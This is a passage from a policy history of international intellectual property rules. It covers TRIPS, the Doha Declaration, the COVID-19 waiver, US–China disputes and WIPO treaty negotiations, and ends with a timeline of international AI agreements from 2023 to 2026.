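India also used the freedom TRIPS left it. Its 2005 law refuses patents on new forms of known substances unless they work better, and in 2013 the Supreme Court relied on this rule to reject a patent on Novartis's cancer drug Glivec. Indian companies already making a drug whose patent application was in storage could generally continue if they paid a royalty. In 2012 India let a local company make one of Bayer's cancer drugs under a compulsory licence.

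The least-developed countries originally had until January 2006 to comply with TRIPS. According to *TRIPS and Its Contents* (Yu, 2020), WTO members extended the deadline to July 2013 on condition that these countries not weaken their existing protection, and later to July 2021 without that condition. In June 2021, members extended it by another 13 years, to July 2034 (UN, 2021). By then, almost 48 years will have passed since the mandate. The extensions cost drug companies little, because these countries account for only about 1% of world trade.

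Some poor countries applied the rules earlier than they had to. Most of the French-speaking African states share a regional patent office, and in 2002 they adopted patent rules close to TRIPS, although most were least-developed countries that still had years left to comply. Other members took a long time even to complete the paperwork. The WTO's council for TRIPS did not finish reviewing Samoa's IP laws until a meeting in November 2026, where it also began reviewing Vanuatu's, according to the WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026).

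### South Africa and the Doha Declaration

In 1997 South Africa, which had one of the world's worst AIDS epidemics, passed a law to make medicines cheaper. Among other things, it allowed parallel imports, so an importer could buy a company's own drug in a country where it was cheaper and sell it in South Africa. In 1998, 39 drug companies and their trade association sued in Pretoria to stop the law. The US government supported the companies by putting South Africa on its Special 301 watch list and withholding some tariff preferences.

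The companies' case was weak under international law, since TRIPS leaves each country free to decide whether to allow parallel imports. The case also hurt their reputation, because a year of AIDS treatment cost more than $10,000 at their prices, and in early 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the same drugs to aid groups for $350. American activists had disrupted Vice President Al Gore's campaign events over the issue in 1999, and the US government had stopped pressing South Africa that September. The companies dropped the case in April 2001, six weeks after the hearings began.

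The African members of the WTO then asked for a declaration that TRIPS allowed governments to act against such epidemics. They had unusual leverage because the United States and the EU wanted to launch a new trade round in Doha that November, which required every member's consent, and an attempt in Seattle two years earlier had failed. Developing countries used the start of this round to limit how TRIPS could be applied against them, much as rich countries had used an earlier round to obtain it. The United States was also in an awkward position because, during the anthrax attacks that autumn, it had threatened to override Bayer's patent on an antibiotic if Bayer did not lower the price.

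The Doha Declaration of November 2001 clarified, in the words of CSIS, that TRIPS "does not and should not prevent" governments from protecting public health. It also confirmed that each country may decide on what grounds to grant compulsory licences. TRIPS already allowed this, so the legal gain was modest. The political gain was larger, because a government that licensed a medicine could now cite a text that the United States had accepted.

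### Eleven years to ratify an amendment

Ministers in Doha left one problem unsolved, the rule that a compulsory licence must mainly supply the domestic market. Rwanda, for example, had no factory that could make AIDS drugs, so a Rwandan licence was useless on its own, and a factory in Canada or India could not get a licence to produce mainly for export to Rwanda. Ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002. The United States blocked the draft that December because it wanted to limit which diseases the solution would cover, and members did not agree until 30 August 2003.

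The solution was a waiver that let a country make a medicine under a compulsory licence and export it to a country that could not make its own. On 6 December 2005, members agreed to make the waiver a permanent amendment, as Third World Network reported. Two thirds of them had to ratify it. By late 2011, only about 39 of the 102 members needed had done so, counting the EU as one, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *WTO General Council Extends Deadline for TRIPS Health Amendment* (2011). The amendment entered into force on 23 January 2017. The head of the WTO, Roberto Azevêdo, called it the first amendment to the WTO's multilateral rules, as Intellectual Property Watch reported (2017).

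| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Doha Declaration to waiver | 1 year 9 months |
| Waiver to adopted amendment | 2 years 3 months |
| Adopted amendment to entry into force | 11 years 1 month |

Few parliaments hurried to ratify the amendment because the waiver already applied, so ratifying changed nothing in practice. The delay therefore does not represent eleven years of opposition. Members had extended the ratification deadline nine times by 2023, and 25 had still not ratified, according to South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026).

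Few countries have used the system either. Rwanda used it to buy AIDS drugs from the Canadian company Apotex in two shipments, in 2008 and 2009. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, describes the system as practically unused and blames its burdensome requirements. The importing country has to notify the WTO of the quantity it needs, the exporter needs a licence for that quantity, and the pills must look different from the ordinary product to prevent anyone from diverting them to rich markets. A generic company has little reason to go through this for one small order.

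The system's low use also has a less damning explanation. Indian companies had been making the older AIDS drugs since before 2005 and could export them without a licence, and some patent owners cut prices or licensed generic companies voluntarily. A buyer might also get a discount by threatening to use the system, without having to use it. But nobody can count the discounts governments obtained this way, and by the time COVID-19 arrived, few developing countries regarded the system as a serious way to get medicines.

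### The COVID-19 waiver

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed that WTO members suspend TRIPS rules during the pandemic for patents, copyright, designs and trade secrets on anything needed to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19. No regulator in Europe or North America had yet approved a vaccine. More than 60 countries eventually sponsored the proposal. The EU, Switzerland and the United Kingdom opposed it, arguing that companies would invest less in the next pandemic if governments took away their rights in this one, and that the existing rules on compulsory licences were enough.

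The United States changed sides in May 2021 and supported a waiver for vaccines, although not for tests or treatments. Even then, a decision took another 13 months. The text ministers adopted on 17 June 2022 gives developing countries five years in which they can license production of COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export as much of the output as they like. Since countries could already grant such licences for their own markets, the main new freedom was in exporting. The text has no useful provision on manufacturing know-how, which companies keep as trade secrets and which a new vaccine producer needs at least as much as the patents.

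Ministers gave themselves six months to settle whether to extend the decision to tests and treatments. They missed that deadline, and in early 2024 members gave up trying to agree.

The 20-month negotiation was quick for the WTO but too slow for the pandemic, because by June 2022 the world had more vaccine doses than it could distribute. According to the WTO, some members at the TRIPS council's November 2026 meeting called the decision late and limited in scope, and one said that bureaucratic burdens had kept countries from using it much. Others answered that companies had developed vaccines so quickly because of strong IP protection. A full waiver in early 2021 would have been a better test of both arguments, though without the know-how it might not have produced many more doses that year.

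### China: threats, then tariffs

Most countries the United States pressed over IP were much weaker than it was. China was too in 1991, but by 2018 it was the world's largest exporter and could retaliate on a large scale. The two countries argued about IP throughout those years, which makes China the closest case to pressure between equals.

| Years | What the United States did | What it obtained |
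|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | Threatened tariffs on about $1.5 billion of imports | Patents on medicines and chemicals; Chinese membership of the Berne Convention |
| 1994–95 | Threatened tariffs on about $1 billion | A plan to enforce copyright, with raids and border checks |
| 1996 | Threatened tariffs on about $2 billion | Closure of factories making pirate discs |
| 2007–10 | Brought a WTO dispute | Changes to the copyright law and to customs rules |
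| 2018–20 | Imposed tariffs on more than $350 billion | The Phase One agreement |

The first threat worked quickly. The United States opened its investigation in 1991, the two governments signed an agreement in January 1992, and China's new patent law took effect in January 1993, twelve years before India's. But Chinese factories went on copying American music, films and software, so the United States made two more threats within four years. The central government could pass a patent law more easily than it could close a factory that a local government profited from.

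WTO membership was a larger incentive that the United States could offer China. China had applied to rejoin the GATT in July 1986, two months before ministers opened the Uruguay Round, and it joined the WTO in December 2001. Until then, its exporters depended on a yearly American decision to renew their normal tariffs. China revised its patent, copyright and trademark laws in 2000 and 2001 and agreed to apply TRIPS in full from its first day of membership, without the five years that other developing countries received in 1995. China's coverage time was therefore short, but only because its negotiation to join had lasted 15 years.

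In April 2007 the United States brought a WTO dispute against China. Chinese prosecutors could not charge someone who sold pirate discs unless the number of copies or the profits passed a threshold, and the United States argued that this left commercial pirates unpunished. This claim mattered most to American film and software companies, but in January 2009 the panel ruled that the United States had not proved it. The United States won on smaller points about Chinese rules that denied copyright to works censors had not approved and let customs officers auction counterfeit goods after removing the label. China changed both rules to comply by March 2010, just under three years after the dispute began.

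By 2017 American complaints were mainly about trade secrets and the pressure on foreign companies to hand technology to Chinese partners in exchange for market access. TRIPS barely covers the second. The US government opened a Section 301 investigation in August 2017 and imposed the first tariffs in July 2018. China retaliated, which neither Brazil nor India had done on any comparable scale. After a year and a half of tariffs on both sides, the governments signed the Phase One agreement on 15 January 2020.

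China changed several laws around that time. A 2019 law forbids officials to force foreign investors to transfer technology. Another 2019 change makes it easier for a company to prove in court that someone stole its trade secrets. The patent law that took effect in June 2021 extends drug patents when approval is slow and lets drug companies challenge a generic before it reaches the market.

However, the agreement left subsidies and state-owned companies to a second phase, which the two governments never concluded. The United States kept most of its tariffs, so China received little relief in return. It is also hard to check whether Chinese officials have stopped pressing companies for technology, because much of the pressure was informal and a company that complains may lose business. The US Trade Representative kept China on the Special 301 priority watch list, and CSIS reports that China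 still uses its IP system and courts to favour domestic inventors.

The Phase One agreement relies on diplomacy alone to settle disputes, with no panel of judges (Abbott, 2025, *The WTO TRIPS Agreement in the Post-WTO World*). If talks fail, the complaining side can take its own measures. This may be the most that two powers of similar strength would accept from each other.

### How much China wanted the rules anyway

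American pressure cannot explain everything China did, because a country with companies like Huawei has its own reasons for wanting courts to enforce patents. In 2011 China's patent office became the world's largest by applications received, and in 2019 Chinese applicants overtook Americans as the largest users of the Patent Cooperation Treaty. These figures somewhat overstate Chinese innovation, since local governments paid companies to apply for patents and many of the patents were worth little. But China also opened special IP courts in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou in 2014, when it faced no American tariffs over IP, and most plaintiffs in Chinese IP cases are Chinese.

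Some other parts of the law match American demands too closely to be a coincidence. The drug patent rules follow the Phase One text, and at first they mainly benefited foreign companies. China asks for less IP protection where it has more influence over the terms. The regional trade agreement it signed with 14 other Asia-Pacific countries in 2020 has fairly modest IP rules, and the push for stricter ones came mostly from Japan and South Korea.

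American threats probably explain China's early laws and the details that favour foreign drug companies, while China's own interest probably explains most of the improvement in its courts. The early threats led China to change its laws within months, but better enforcement took around 20 years and came when Chinese companies needed it too.

According to Abbott, the threat of retaliation also restrains both sides. The United States could cancel Chinese companies' patents on national security grounds, but China could then cancel American companies' patents, and Abbott thinks American industry would probably lose more. He adds that this balance has been shifting.

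### Stricter rules through trade deals

Many drug, film and software companies saw TRIPS as only a beginning, but they could not get stricter rules through the WTO, where the 2003 ministerial meeting in Cancún collapsed. US Trade Representative Robert Zoellick then wrote that the United States would divide the "can-do" countries from the "won't-do" countries and pursue free trade with the first group.

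American trade agreements typically require longer copyright terms, extra patent time for drugs that regulators were slow to approve, and several years in which a generic company may not rely on the original company's test results. The EU has concentrated more on enforcement and on protecting geographical names. These deals can be negotiated quickly, as when the United States and Australia took less than a year to conclude theirs in February 2004.

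A bilateral deal on IP also spreads further than one on tariffs, because the most-favoured-nation rule in TRIPS makes no general exception for later trade agreements. If Chile gives American drug companies extra patent time, it has to give Swiss and Indian companies the same. The United States could raise standards for everyone by negotiating with one country at a time. The Swiss drug industry benefited without Switzerland offering Chile anything.

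These rules depended heavily on American leverage. Twelve Pacific countries, including the United States, had signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which contained strict rules on drug patents and copyright that the United States had demanded. The other eleven had accepted those rules to gain access to the American market. When President Trump withdrew in 2017, they kept most of the agreement but suspended many of the IP rules.

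The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was an attempt to do the same with a larger group. The United States, the EU, Japan and a few others negotiated it between 2007 and 2011, outside both the WTO and WIPO and largely in secret. Yu recalls that WIPO's head, Francis Gurry, worried that countries were "taking matters into their own hands". Most developing countries took no part in the talks and could not block the text.

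In early 2012, tens of thousands of people in Poland, Germany and elsewhere protested against the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), mainly because they feared it would lead to policing of the internet. On 4 July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. ACTA never entered into force because it needed six ratifications and only Japan ratified it. Abbott blames industry for overreaching and notes that parts of the text conflicted with the negotiating countries' own laws. Leaving out reluctant governments had made it easier to agree on a text, but the negotiators still needed approval from their own parliaments.

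These deals also changed how developing countries saw TRIPS. The economist Michael Finger had estimated that it cost them $60 billion a year, but Yu found that much of their anger had faded by the agreement's 25th anniversary in 2019. TRIPS had begun to look moderate compared with what the United States was asking for in bilateral talks, and governments could answer new demands by saying their laws already complied with it. By then, the companies and governments that had wanted TRIPS were the more disappointed side.

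### Enforcement without an appeals court

The WTO's system for settling disputes, which was the main attraction of the trade talks for drug and entertainment companies, has not worked properly since December 2019. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments until too few judges remained to hear a case. The Appellate Body now has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

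As a substitute, the EU, China and some other members agreed in 2020 to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. In July 2025 these arbitrators ruled for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that had stopped owners of telecoms patents from suing abroad. So China and the EU can still enforce TRIPS against each other, but the United States does not take part in the arrangement.

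Abbott regards the WTO as largely an afterthought in trade policy, and he thinks its breakdown shows that a few trade lawyers could never really tell the United States, the EU and China what to do. But he expects the standards in TRIPS to survive. Countries have written them into national laws that are hard to change and that local companies now rely on, and many trade agreements repeat them. He compares TRIPS to a body of commercial custom that traders follow because they expect others to. In 2024 WTO members notified 116 new or amended IP laws and regulations, by then mostly updates of older ones.

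This is convincing for countries that already apply the rules and have companies that benefit from them. It is less convincing for a poor country that has yet to introduce medicine patents and might one day consider not doing so. Such a country would probably face pressure directly from the United States. The trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025 gives some idea of what that pressure could look like. Its IP obligations fall only on Malaysia, and either government can act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken the agreement. A country in Malaysia's position has less protection than TRIPS gave it, because the United States can raise tariffs without a panel's approval.

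### Yaoundé, March 2026

The WTO's latest dispute over TRIPS concerns non-violation complaints, which are brought against countries that have not broken any rule. Suppose a country grants a Swiss company a patent on a new drug, as TRIPS requires, but caps the drug's price so low that the company earns almost nothing. Switzerland might argue that the cap deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably expect from the agreement. TRIPS ruled out such complaints for five years, and from 2001 ministers regularly renewed a promise not to bring them.

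Most members, including the EU, Japan and Canada, wanted to continue the ban on non-violation and situation complaints or make it permanent, according to South Centre's *Pending the Moratorium the Status of Non Violation and Situation Complaints* (2026). The United States and Switzerland thought the complaints should be allowed. The ban survived for so long partly because the United States also wanted a ban on customs duties on downloads and other digital transmissions, which members negotiated at the same meetings. Kilic (2026), in *The Moratorium the AI Industry Cannot Afford to Lose*, describes how members repeatedly agreed to one ban in exchange for the other. She also warns that American AI companies have an interest in keeping the ban on complaints, because other countries could use them to attack the copyright exceptions that the companies rely on to train their models.

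In Yaoundé, Cameroon, the exchange broke down. The United States wanted the ban on digital duties to be permanent. Its ambassador, Barloon (2026), said in *WTO General Council Meeting* that it then offered to extend both bans to the end of 2030, and that 164 members supported this compromise and two did not. *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired* (Gervais, 2026) identifies the two as Brazil and Turkey. Ministers therefore decided nothing on TRIPS complaints, and the ban on them lapsed when the conference closed on 30 March. The offer stayed open until the WTO's General Council met in May, but members still could not agree. Barloon declared that the ban "will not be resurrected" and that members could now file complaints.

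The South Centre disagrees, arguing that TRIPS requires members to decide by consensus how these complaints would work before anyone can bring one, which they have never done. Gervais, a law professor who has followed the issue since the Uruguay Round, thinks members can file complaints but would find them very hard to win, since TRIPS sets minimum standards and does not promise a particular level of sales. He expects governments to use the threat of a complaint mainly as leverage in bilateral talks. That seems right, particularly while a government that loses can stall the case by appealing to a court that has no judges.

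Members have shown little sign that they can settle the matter. No official WTO negotiation had made real progress for at least two years, according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026), and the General Council's meeting that October ended without any decisions. Barloon said in May that any future for WTO negotiations would be among groups of willing members. The United States had obtained TRIPS in 1994 by insisting on the opposite, a package that every member had to accept whole. Smaller groups also face opposition at the WTO. An agreement on electronic commerce has 67 participants, but other members are blocking its recognition as a WTO agreement, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

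## 1996–2026: what WIPO could and could not agree

WIPO kept making treaties after TRIPS moved the strictest IP rules into the trade system. Its members adopted ten treaties between 1996 and 2024, counting new versions of two older agreements, one on designs and one on place names. They gave up on a treaty about which inventions qualify for a patent, and they have discussed a treaty for broadcasters since 1998 without adopting it.

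| Treaty | Talks began | Text adopted | In force | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two "internet treaties", on copyright and on performers and recordings | 1991 | December 1996 | March and May 2002 | Copyright treaty has 119 parties |
| Patent Law Treaty | 1995 | June 2000 | April 2005 | 44 parties, without China, Germany or India |
| Substantive Patent Law Treaty | November 2000 | Never | – | On hold since April 2006 |
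| Beijing Treaty, on film and television performers | 1996 | June 2012, after a failed conference in 2000 | April 2020 | United States has signed but not ratified |
| Marrakesh Treaty, on books for blind readers | 2009 | June 2013 | September 2016 | 104 parties, covering 130 countries |
| Genetic resources treaty | 2000 | May 2024 | Not yet | 4 of the 15 ratifications it needs |
| Riyadh Design Law Treaty | About 2005 | November 2024 | Not yet | 4 of the 15 ratifications it needs |
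| Broadcasting treaty | 1998 | Never | – | Still in committee |

WIPO (2025) listed 118 parties to the copyright treaty, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *WIPO Copyright Treaty (WCT)* adds the Bahamas from October 2026. The counts for the two 2024 treaties date from July and August 2026.

The internet treaties were fairly easy to agree on. They let authors, performers and record companies control whether their work goes online, and they require countries to act against people who break digital copy protection. The United States and Europe both wanted this, and in 1996 few countries had internet companies that would have objected. The 1996 conference left out two harder subjects, databases and actors' rights in films. A second conference, in December 2000, agreed on 19 of 20 articles about actors but could not agree on whether an actor's rights pass automatically to the producer, the subject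 of the remaining one. American studios needed the transfer to be automatic, and the EU would not impose that rule on its members. The treaty that governments adopted in Beijing in 2012 lets each country decide.

The Beijing Treaty then took nearly eight years to get the 30 ratifications it needed. Yang wrote in *Beijing treaty on audiovisual performances ratified* that six to ten years is usual, but no other treaty in the table took that long. The number of ratifications required makes a big difference. The Patent Law Treaty needed only ten, and it entered into force with members such as Croatia, Kyrgyzstan and Nigeria but without any of the countries where companies file most of their patents. The United States joined in December 2013 and Japan in June 2016 (WIPO, *Patent Law Treaty*, 2025).

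### The patent law talks, 2000–2006

The Patent Law Treaty limits the paperwork and other formalities that a patent office may demand, and leaves each country to decide what counts as an invention. Five months after governments adopted it, WIPO's patent committee decided to work on the substance of patent law, according to WIPO's *Draft Substantive Patent Law Treaty*. The committee had a first draft by May 2001.

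Companies could lose patent rights because national rules differed, a problem such a treaty could have solved. An engineer who presented a new pump at a conference and applied for patents six months later could still get one in the United States, which allowed a one-year grace period, but not in most of Europe, where the invention no longer counted as new after the presentation. If every patent office used the same tests, applicants would avoid such traps. Offices could also rely on each other's examinations, which would help small offices most because they have few examiners.

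But the draft grew to cover what can be patented and the grounds on which an office may refuse an application, which TRIPS had largely left open. For example, a closed list of grounds for refusal might have ruled out India's 2005 restriction on patenting new forms of known drugs.

For their part, developing countries wanted patent applicants to disclose where they had obtained any plants, animals or microbes used in an invention, and any traditional knowledge about them. In 1995 two researchers in Mississippi had received an American patent on using turmeric to heal wounds, which Indians had done for centuries. An Indian research council got the patent cancelled two years later by producing old texts. With a disclosure rule, the examiner would at least have known where to look for evidence of earlier use.

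In 2004 the United States, Japan and the European Patent Office proposed to concentrate on four topics: the grace period, novelty, inventive step (whether an invention is more than obvious), and prior art (the existing knowledge against which an office judges novelty and inventive step). The Friends of Development, which included Argentina and Brazil, refused to separate these from the other issues. Intellectual Property Watch's *Agreement Out Of Reach In WIPO Patent Harmonisation Talks* (2005) reported that developing countries wanted disclosure on an equal footing with the other issues, and that China supported including it in the patent talks.

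WIPO's members then tried to agree on an agenda in three steps. They held an open forum in March 2006, followed by an informal meeting in April that was supposed to produce a work programme for the third step, a formal session. Balasubramaniam (2006) describes the April meeting in *Deadlock in Informal WIPO patent committee*. The Friends of Development brought nine issues, including technology transfer, exceptions to patent rights and disclosure. The United States and Japan said that so many would make the programme "unmanageable". The EU was willing to add three of the nine, but not disclosure of origin. Switzerland, speaking for the industrial countries, could not accept the nine unless the original four issues went on a fast track. After three days the British chairman concluded that it was too early to go ahead, and the talks stopped.

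According to WIPO's *Patent Law Harmonization* (2006), the countries that wanted the fast track argued that better examination was in everyone's interest, and that the four topics would not be the last. They were probably right about examination. But once developing countries had agreed to the four topics, they would have had nothing left to trade for disclosure, and the rich countries had not guaranteed that it would follow. Refusing also carried risks. Law Wire (2006) reported that some officials feared the end of the talks would take away a bargaining chip, and that the United States intended to pursue harmonisation elsewhere, including in bilateral talks.

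### The Development Agenda

During the patent dispute, developing countries also tried to change WIPO's purpose. In 2004 Argentina and Brazil, with twelve other countries, proposed a "Development Agenda". They argued that WIPO treated stronger IP as good in itself, although thirty years earlier the UN had given it the task of helping technology reach poor countries. The United States thought WIPO was already doing a good deal for development and proposed a database to match donors with projects.

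After three years of talks, governments had reduced their 111 proposals to 45 recommendations, which they adopted in autumn 2007. Under the recommendations, WIPO should take account of countries' different levels of development when it prepares treaties, consider costs as well as benefits, and examine how much freedom existing treaties leave governments. A new permanent committee oversees the work.

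These recommendations do not oblige any government to accept a treaty. They mainly changed which proposals delegates could dismiss without discussion. In April 2006 the United States and Portugal had objected to discussing alternative ways of promoting innovation because they thought the subject lay outside the patent committee's remit. That argument became harder to make once all members had agreed that development was part of WIPO's work. Exceptions to copyright, which allow uses without the owner's permission, had been under discussion since 2004, and some have been on the agenda of every copyright committee session since 2012. Brazil still defends that work as part of the Development Agenda, according to the Geneva Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Breakthrough at SCCR48*.

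The agenda probably also slowed some treaties, because developing countries could now ask for something in return whenever a rich country wanted new rights. The delay would have been justified if the agenda had regularly produced treaties that developing countries wanted, but it has produced only two, one of which is not yet in force.

### Marrakesh: a treaty for blind readers

Very few books are available in braille, large print or audio, and before 2013 copyright made it harder to share those that existed. Many countries let a library for blind people make a copy without asking the publisher, but the exception usually didn't cover sending that copy abroad. A Spanish library that had spent weeks turning a textbook into braille often could not legally send the file to Argentina, so an Argentine charity had to repeat the work or its readers went without.

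The World Blind Union drafted a treaty, and Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay put it to the copyright committee in May 2009. A non-lawyer could understand its two main duties. Each country had to allow accessible copies in its own law and let approved organisations exchange them across borders.

Few people wanted to argue in public against books for the blind, but publishers and the American film industry worried that a treaty limiting copyright would set a precedent, and for some time the EU preferred non-binding rules. Negotiators addressed these worries partly by narrowing the treaty. It covers books and other texts but not films, and it applies to people who are blind or have another disability that prevents them from reading print, but not to deaf people. A conference in Marrakesh adopted it by consensus in June 2013, just over four years after it was proposed.

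The Marrakesh Treaty entered into force on 30 September 2016, three months after the twentieth ratification, according to WIPO's *Status of the Marrakesh Treaty* (2026). The first twenty countries, listed in Managing IP's *Marrakesh Treaty brought into force by Canada accession*, were mostly developing countries, among them India, Brazil and Mali, and none was in the EU. The countries with the largest collections joined later. The treaty bound the EU and Japan from January 2019 and the United States from May 2019, and China ratified it in 2022. Coverage of the main collections therefore came about two and a half years after the treaty entered into force and ten years after it was proposed.

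By July 2026 the treaty had 104 parties. At a meeting that month, recorded in WIPO's *Draft Report* (2026), the founder of the Argentine digital library Tiflolibros said that exchanges through a WIPO-backed service were giving Argentine readers access to more than 75,000 works. But the World Blind Union complained that some countries that had ratified the treaty had still not fully aligned their copyright laws with it, and a speaker from Ghana said that widespread access was a long way off. A country can join by sending WIPO a document, but scanning the books also requires funding.

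### Genetic resources: 24 years for a disclosure rule

The demand for disclosure predates the treaty it helped to block. Colombia raised it in 1999, while the patent committee was trying to finish the treaty on paperwork. Including disclosure would have delayed that treaty, so in 2000 WIPO's members set up a separate committee on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore. In the patent talks that followed, the industrial countries argued that disclosure belonged in that committee, which for many years did not finish anything either.

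Governments finally adopted a text by consensus on 24 May 2024. If an invention is based on a plant or another genetic resource, the applicant has to name the resource's country of origin or, failing that, its source. If the invention is based on traditional knowledge, the applicant has to name the Indigenous people or community that provided it. An applicant who knows neither can declare that, according to JD Supra.

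The duty is only to disclose. A company does not have to pay the community or prove that it had permission, and the patent office does not have to check the answer. A country must normally let an applicant correct a failure to disclose before penalizing it, and may not cancel a patent for that failure alone unless there was fraud. According to Infojustice, delegates accepted limits on the harsher penalties because they hoped applicants would then disclose more willingly. This may be true, though industrial countries had also spent two decades resisting anything that could put a granted patent at risk.

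Wendland (2026), a former WIPO director, is more enthusiastic in *Genetic Resources and Traditional Knowledge Treaty*. He calls the treaty the first IP treaty that countries of the global South proposed, which seems to overlook Marrakesh. But he concedes that the text is silent or vague on some key points, as consensus texts often are. About 35 national and regional disclosure rules already exist, and one purpose of the treaty was to make them more alike. Wendland fears that countries will interpret the treaty differently and that the rules will stay fragmented.

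By July 2026 only Albania, Malawi, Peru and Uganda had joined the treaty. Forty-four countries signed, most of them African, so 15 ratifications are likely eventually. Which countries ratify matters more than how many. If an American cosmetics company applies for a US patent on an extract from a Malawian tree, Malawi's membership doesn't affect the application, because the duty applies only in members' patent offices. Wendland reports strong resistance from the United States and some other industrial countries, though he thinks Australia and Switzerland may join. Developing countries had the same difficulty with the Stockholm Protocol on textbooks in 1967.

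### Designs and broadcasts

The Riyadh treaty harmonises the paperwork for registering industrial designs, such as the shape of a chair. Governments left out the most important question of substance, which is how long protection lasts. IPwars' *A Designs Law Treaty* (2024) describes two competing proposals in the draft, either at least 15 years or a choice between 15 years and the 10 in TRIPS, but delegates could not agree on either. African countries had asked for a disclosure rule for designs that draw on traditional culture, and the final text permits such rules without requiring them. Petosevic's *Georgia Accedes to Riyadh Design Law Treaty* (2026) lists four parties as of August 2026: Albania, El Salvador, Georgia and Saudi Arabia.

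The broadcasting treaty is meant to help television and radio stations stop others from retransmitting their signals. The copyright committee has discussed it at every session since 1998, including two special sessions in 2007, according to WIPO's *Report on the Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR)* (2026). In December 2025 nobody objected to the wording of seven articles in the latest draft, and four more needed only technical changes. But delegates still disagreed on most of the treaty's substance: which rights broadcasters would get, what the exceptions would be and how far foreign broadcasters would be treated like domestic ones.

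### Why some talks stalled and others did not

WIPO's practice of deciding by consensus gives a few determined governments a great deal of power and helps to explain why the texts are vague. Many people blame this practice, but it also produced every treaty in the table, including Marrakesh in four years. Members can apply it loosely when they want to, as in July 2022, when the General Assembly called the conference on genetic resources despite American and Japanese reservations. A majority vote would not have made the losing side ratify, as the failed revision of the Paris Convention had already suggested.

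WIPO's lack of trade rewards and threats better explains what its members could agree on than whether they could agree at all. Since 1996 they have adopted no treaty that, like TRIPS, raised patent standards against the wishes of developing countries. The treaties they did adopt either dealt with procedure or had support, or at least little opposition, among both developed and developing countries. Countries sometimes used trade pressure later to widen membership. The United States required partners in its bilateral trade deals to join the internet treaties, and Singapore and Bahrain joined the copyright treaty in 2005 after signing such deals.

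Those deals also gave strong states a better option outside WIPO. This explains the end of the patent talks quite well, because the United States could let them fail and ask for stricter patent rules one country at a time. It explains little about broadcasting, because the EU was still asking for a treaty in 2025 (Council of the EU, 2025) and would hardly have spent 27 years on it if it had a good substitute.

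Nor is there a general lack of demand for a broadcasting treaty. The Philippines also wants one, and argues that broadcasters in developing countries suffer most from piracy. *PH presses WIPO to finalize long-delayed Broadcasting Treaty* (Newsbytes.PH, 2026) reports its latest appeal. *WIPO General Assembly 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), argues that broadcasters could have had a narrower treaty for more than two decades if they had not also asked for rights over the content they transmit. KEI is not neutral, since it has long opposed the wider version, but the three subjects still in dispute fit its account. Weak demand is a better explanation for designs, where talks took almost twenty years and only four governments had ratified the resulting treaty within 21 months.

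Money seems to have mattered more than any of these. The closest comparison to Marrakesh is the set of exceptions that developing countries want for libraries, archives and schools. The same committee handles both under the same rules, many of the same countries want both, and neither comes with trade benefits. But publishers earned very little from braille, while schools and universities are among their best customers. The exception for blind readers became a treaty in four years, and the others have produced none in more than twenty. This is only one comparison, and blind readers also had more public sympathy than librarians. Still, in most of the cases in the table, talks moved fastest when the treaty would cost little to industries in the countries that could refuse it.

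Tied demands arise partly for the same reason. Countries that cannot offer trade benefits or threaten sanctions can still withhold consent from a treaty others want until they get one of their own. This produced nothing in 2006, but in 2022 the General Assembly called the conferences on designs, which rich countries wanted, and on genetic resources at the same session, and both ended in a treaty. The African countries are now trying it again. Third World Network reported that in May 2026 they made a conference on broadcasting conditional on similar progress towards a binding treaty on exceptions for libraries, schools and people with disabilities. Publishers have more at stake this time than anyone did in 2022, so another few years of talks about both treaties seem more likely than agreement on both.

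## 2023–2026: international agreements on AI so far

Governments have spent much less time on AI rules than on the rights of broadcasters, and they have produced little binding law on AI. By early December 2026 they had adopted one treaty on AI and human rights, which was not yet in force, and 29 states had signed another that founds an organisation in Shanghai. The other outcomes were declarations, dialogues and decisions to continue talks.

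| Date | Text | Binding | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No | Signed | Signed |
| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention on AI | Yes, once in force | Signed, not ratified | Not signed |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | No | Refused | Signed |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Yes, once in force | Not signed | Signed |
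| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | No | Not signed | Not signed |
| September 2026 | US–China dialogue and incident channel | No | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Paris Declaration | No | Not signed | Not signed |
| November 2026 | Two more years of talks on autonomous weapons | No | Accepted | Accepted |

### Four summits

The first AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration stating that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

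The agreement between governments did not last. At the Paris summit of February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement that China accepted. The fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was mostly about AI's economic and social benefits. Governments could prepare each of these texts in a few months, mainly because signing them did not require any government to change its laws.

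### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. According to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*, a committee began studying in 2019 whether a binding AI treaty was feasible. On 30 June 2022 the member governments asked the committee's successor to write one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU and 11 non-member countries, including the United States and Canada but not China, joined in the drafting.

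Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and states could sign it from 5 September, when justice ministers met in Vilnius. Negotiations took just under two years from the mandate, slightly less than for the Paris Convention. Including the feasibility study, the process took about five years.

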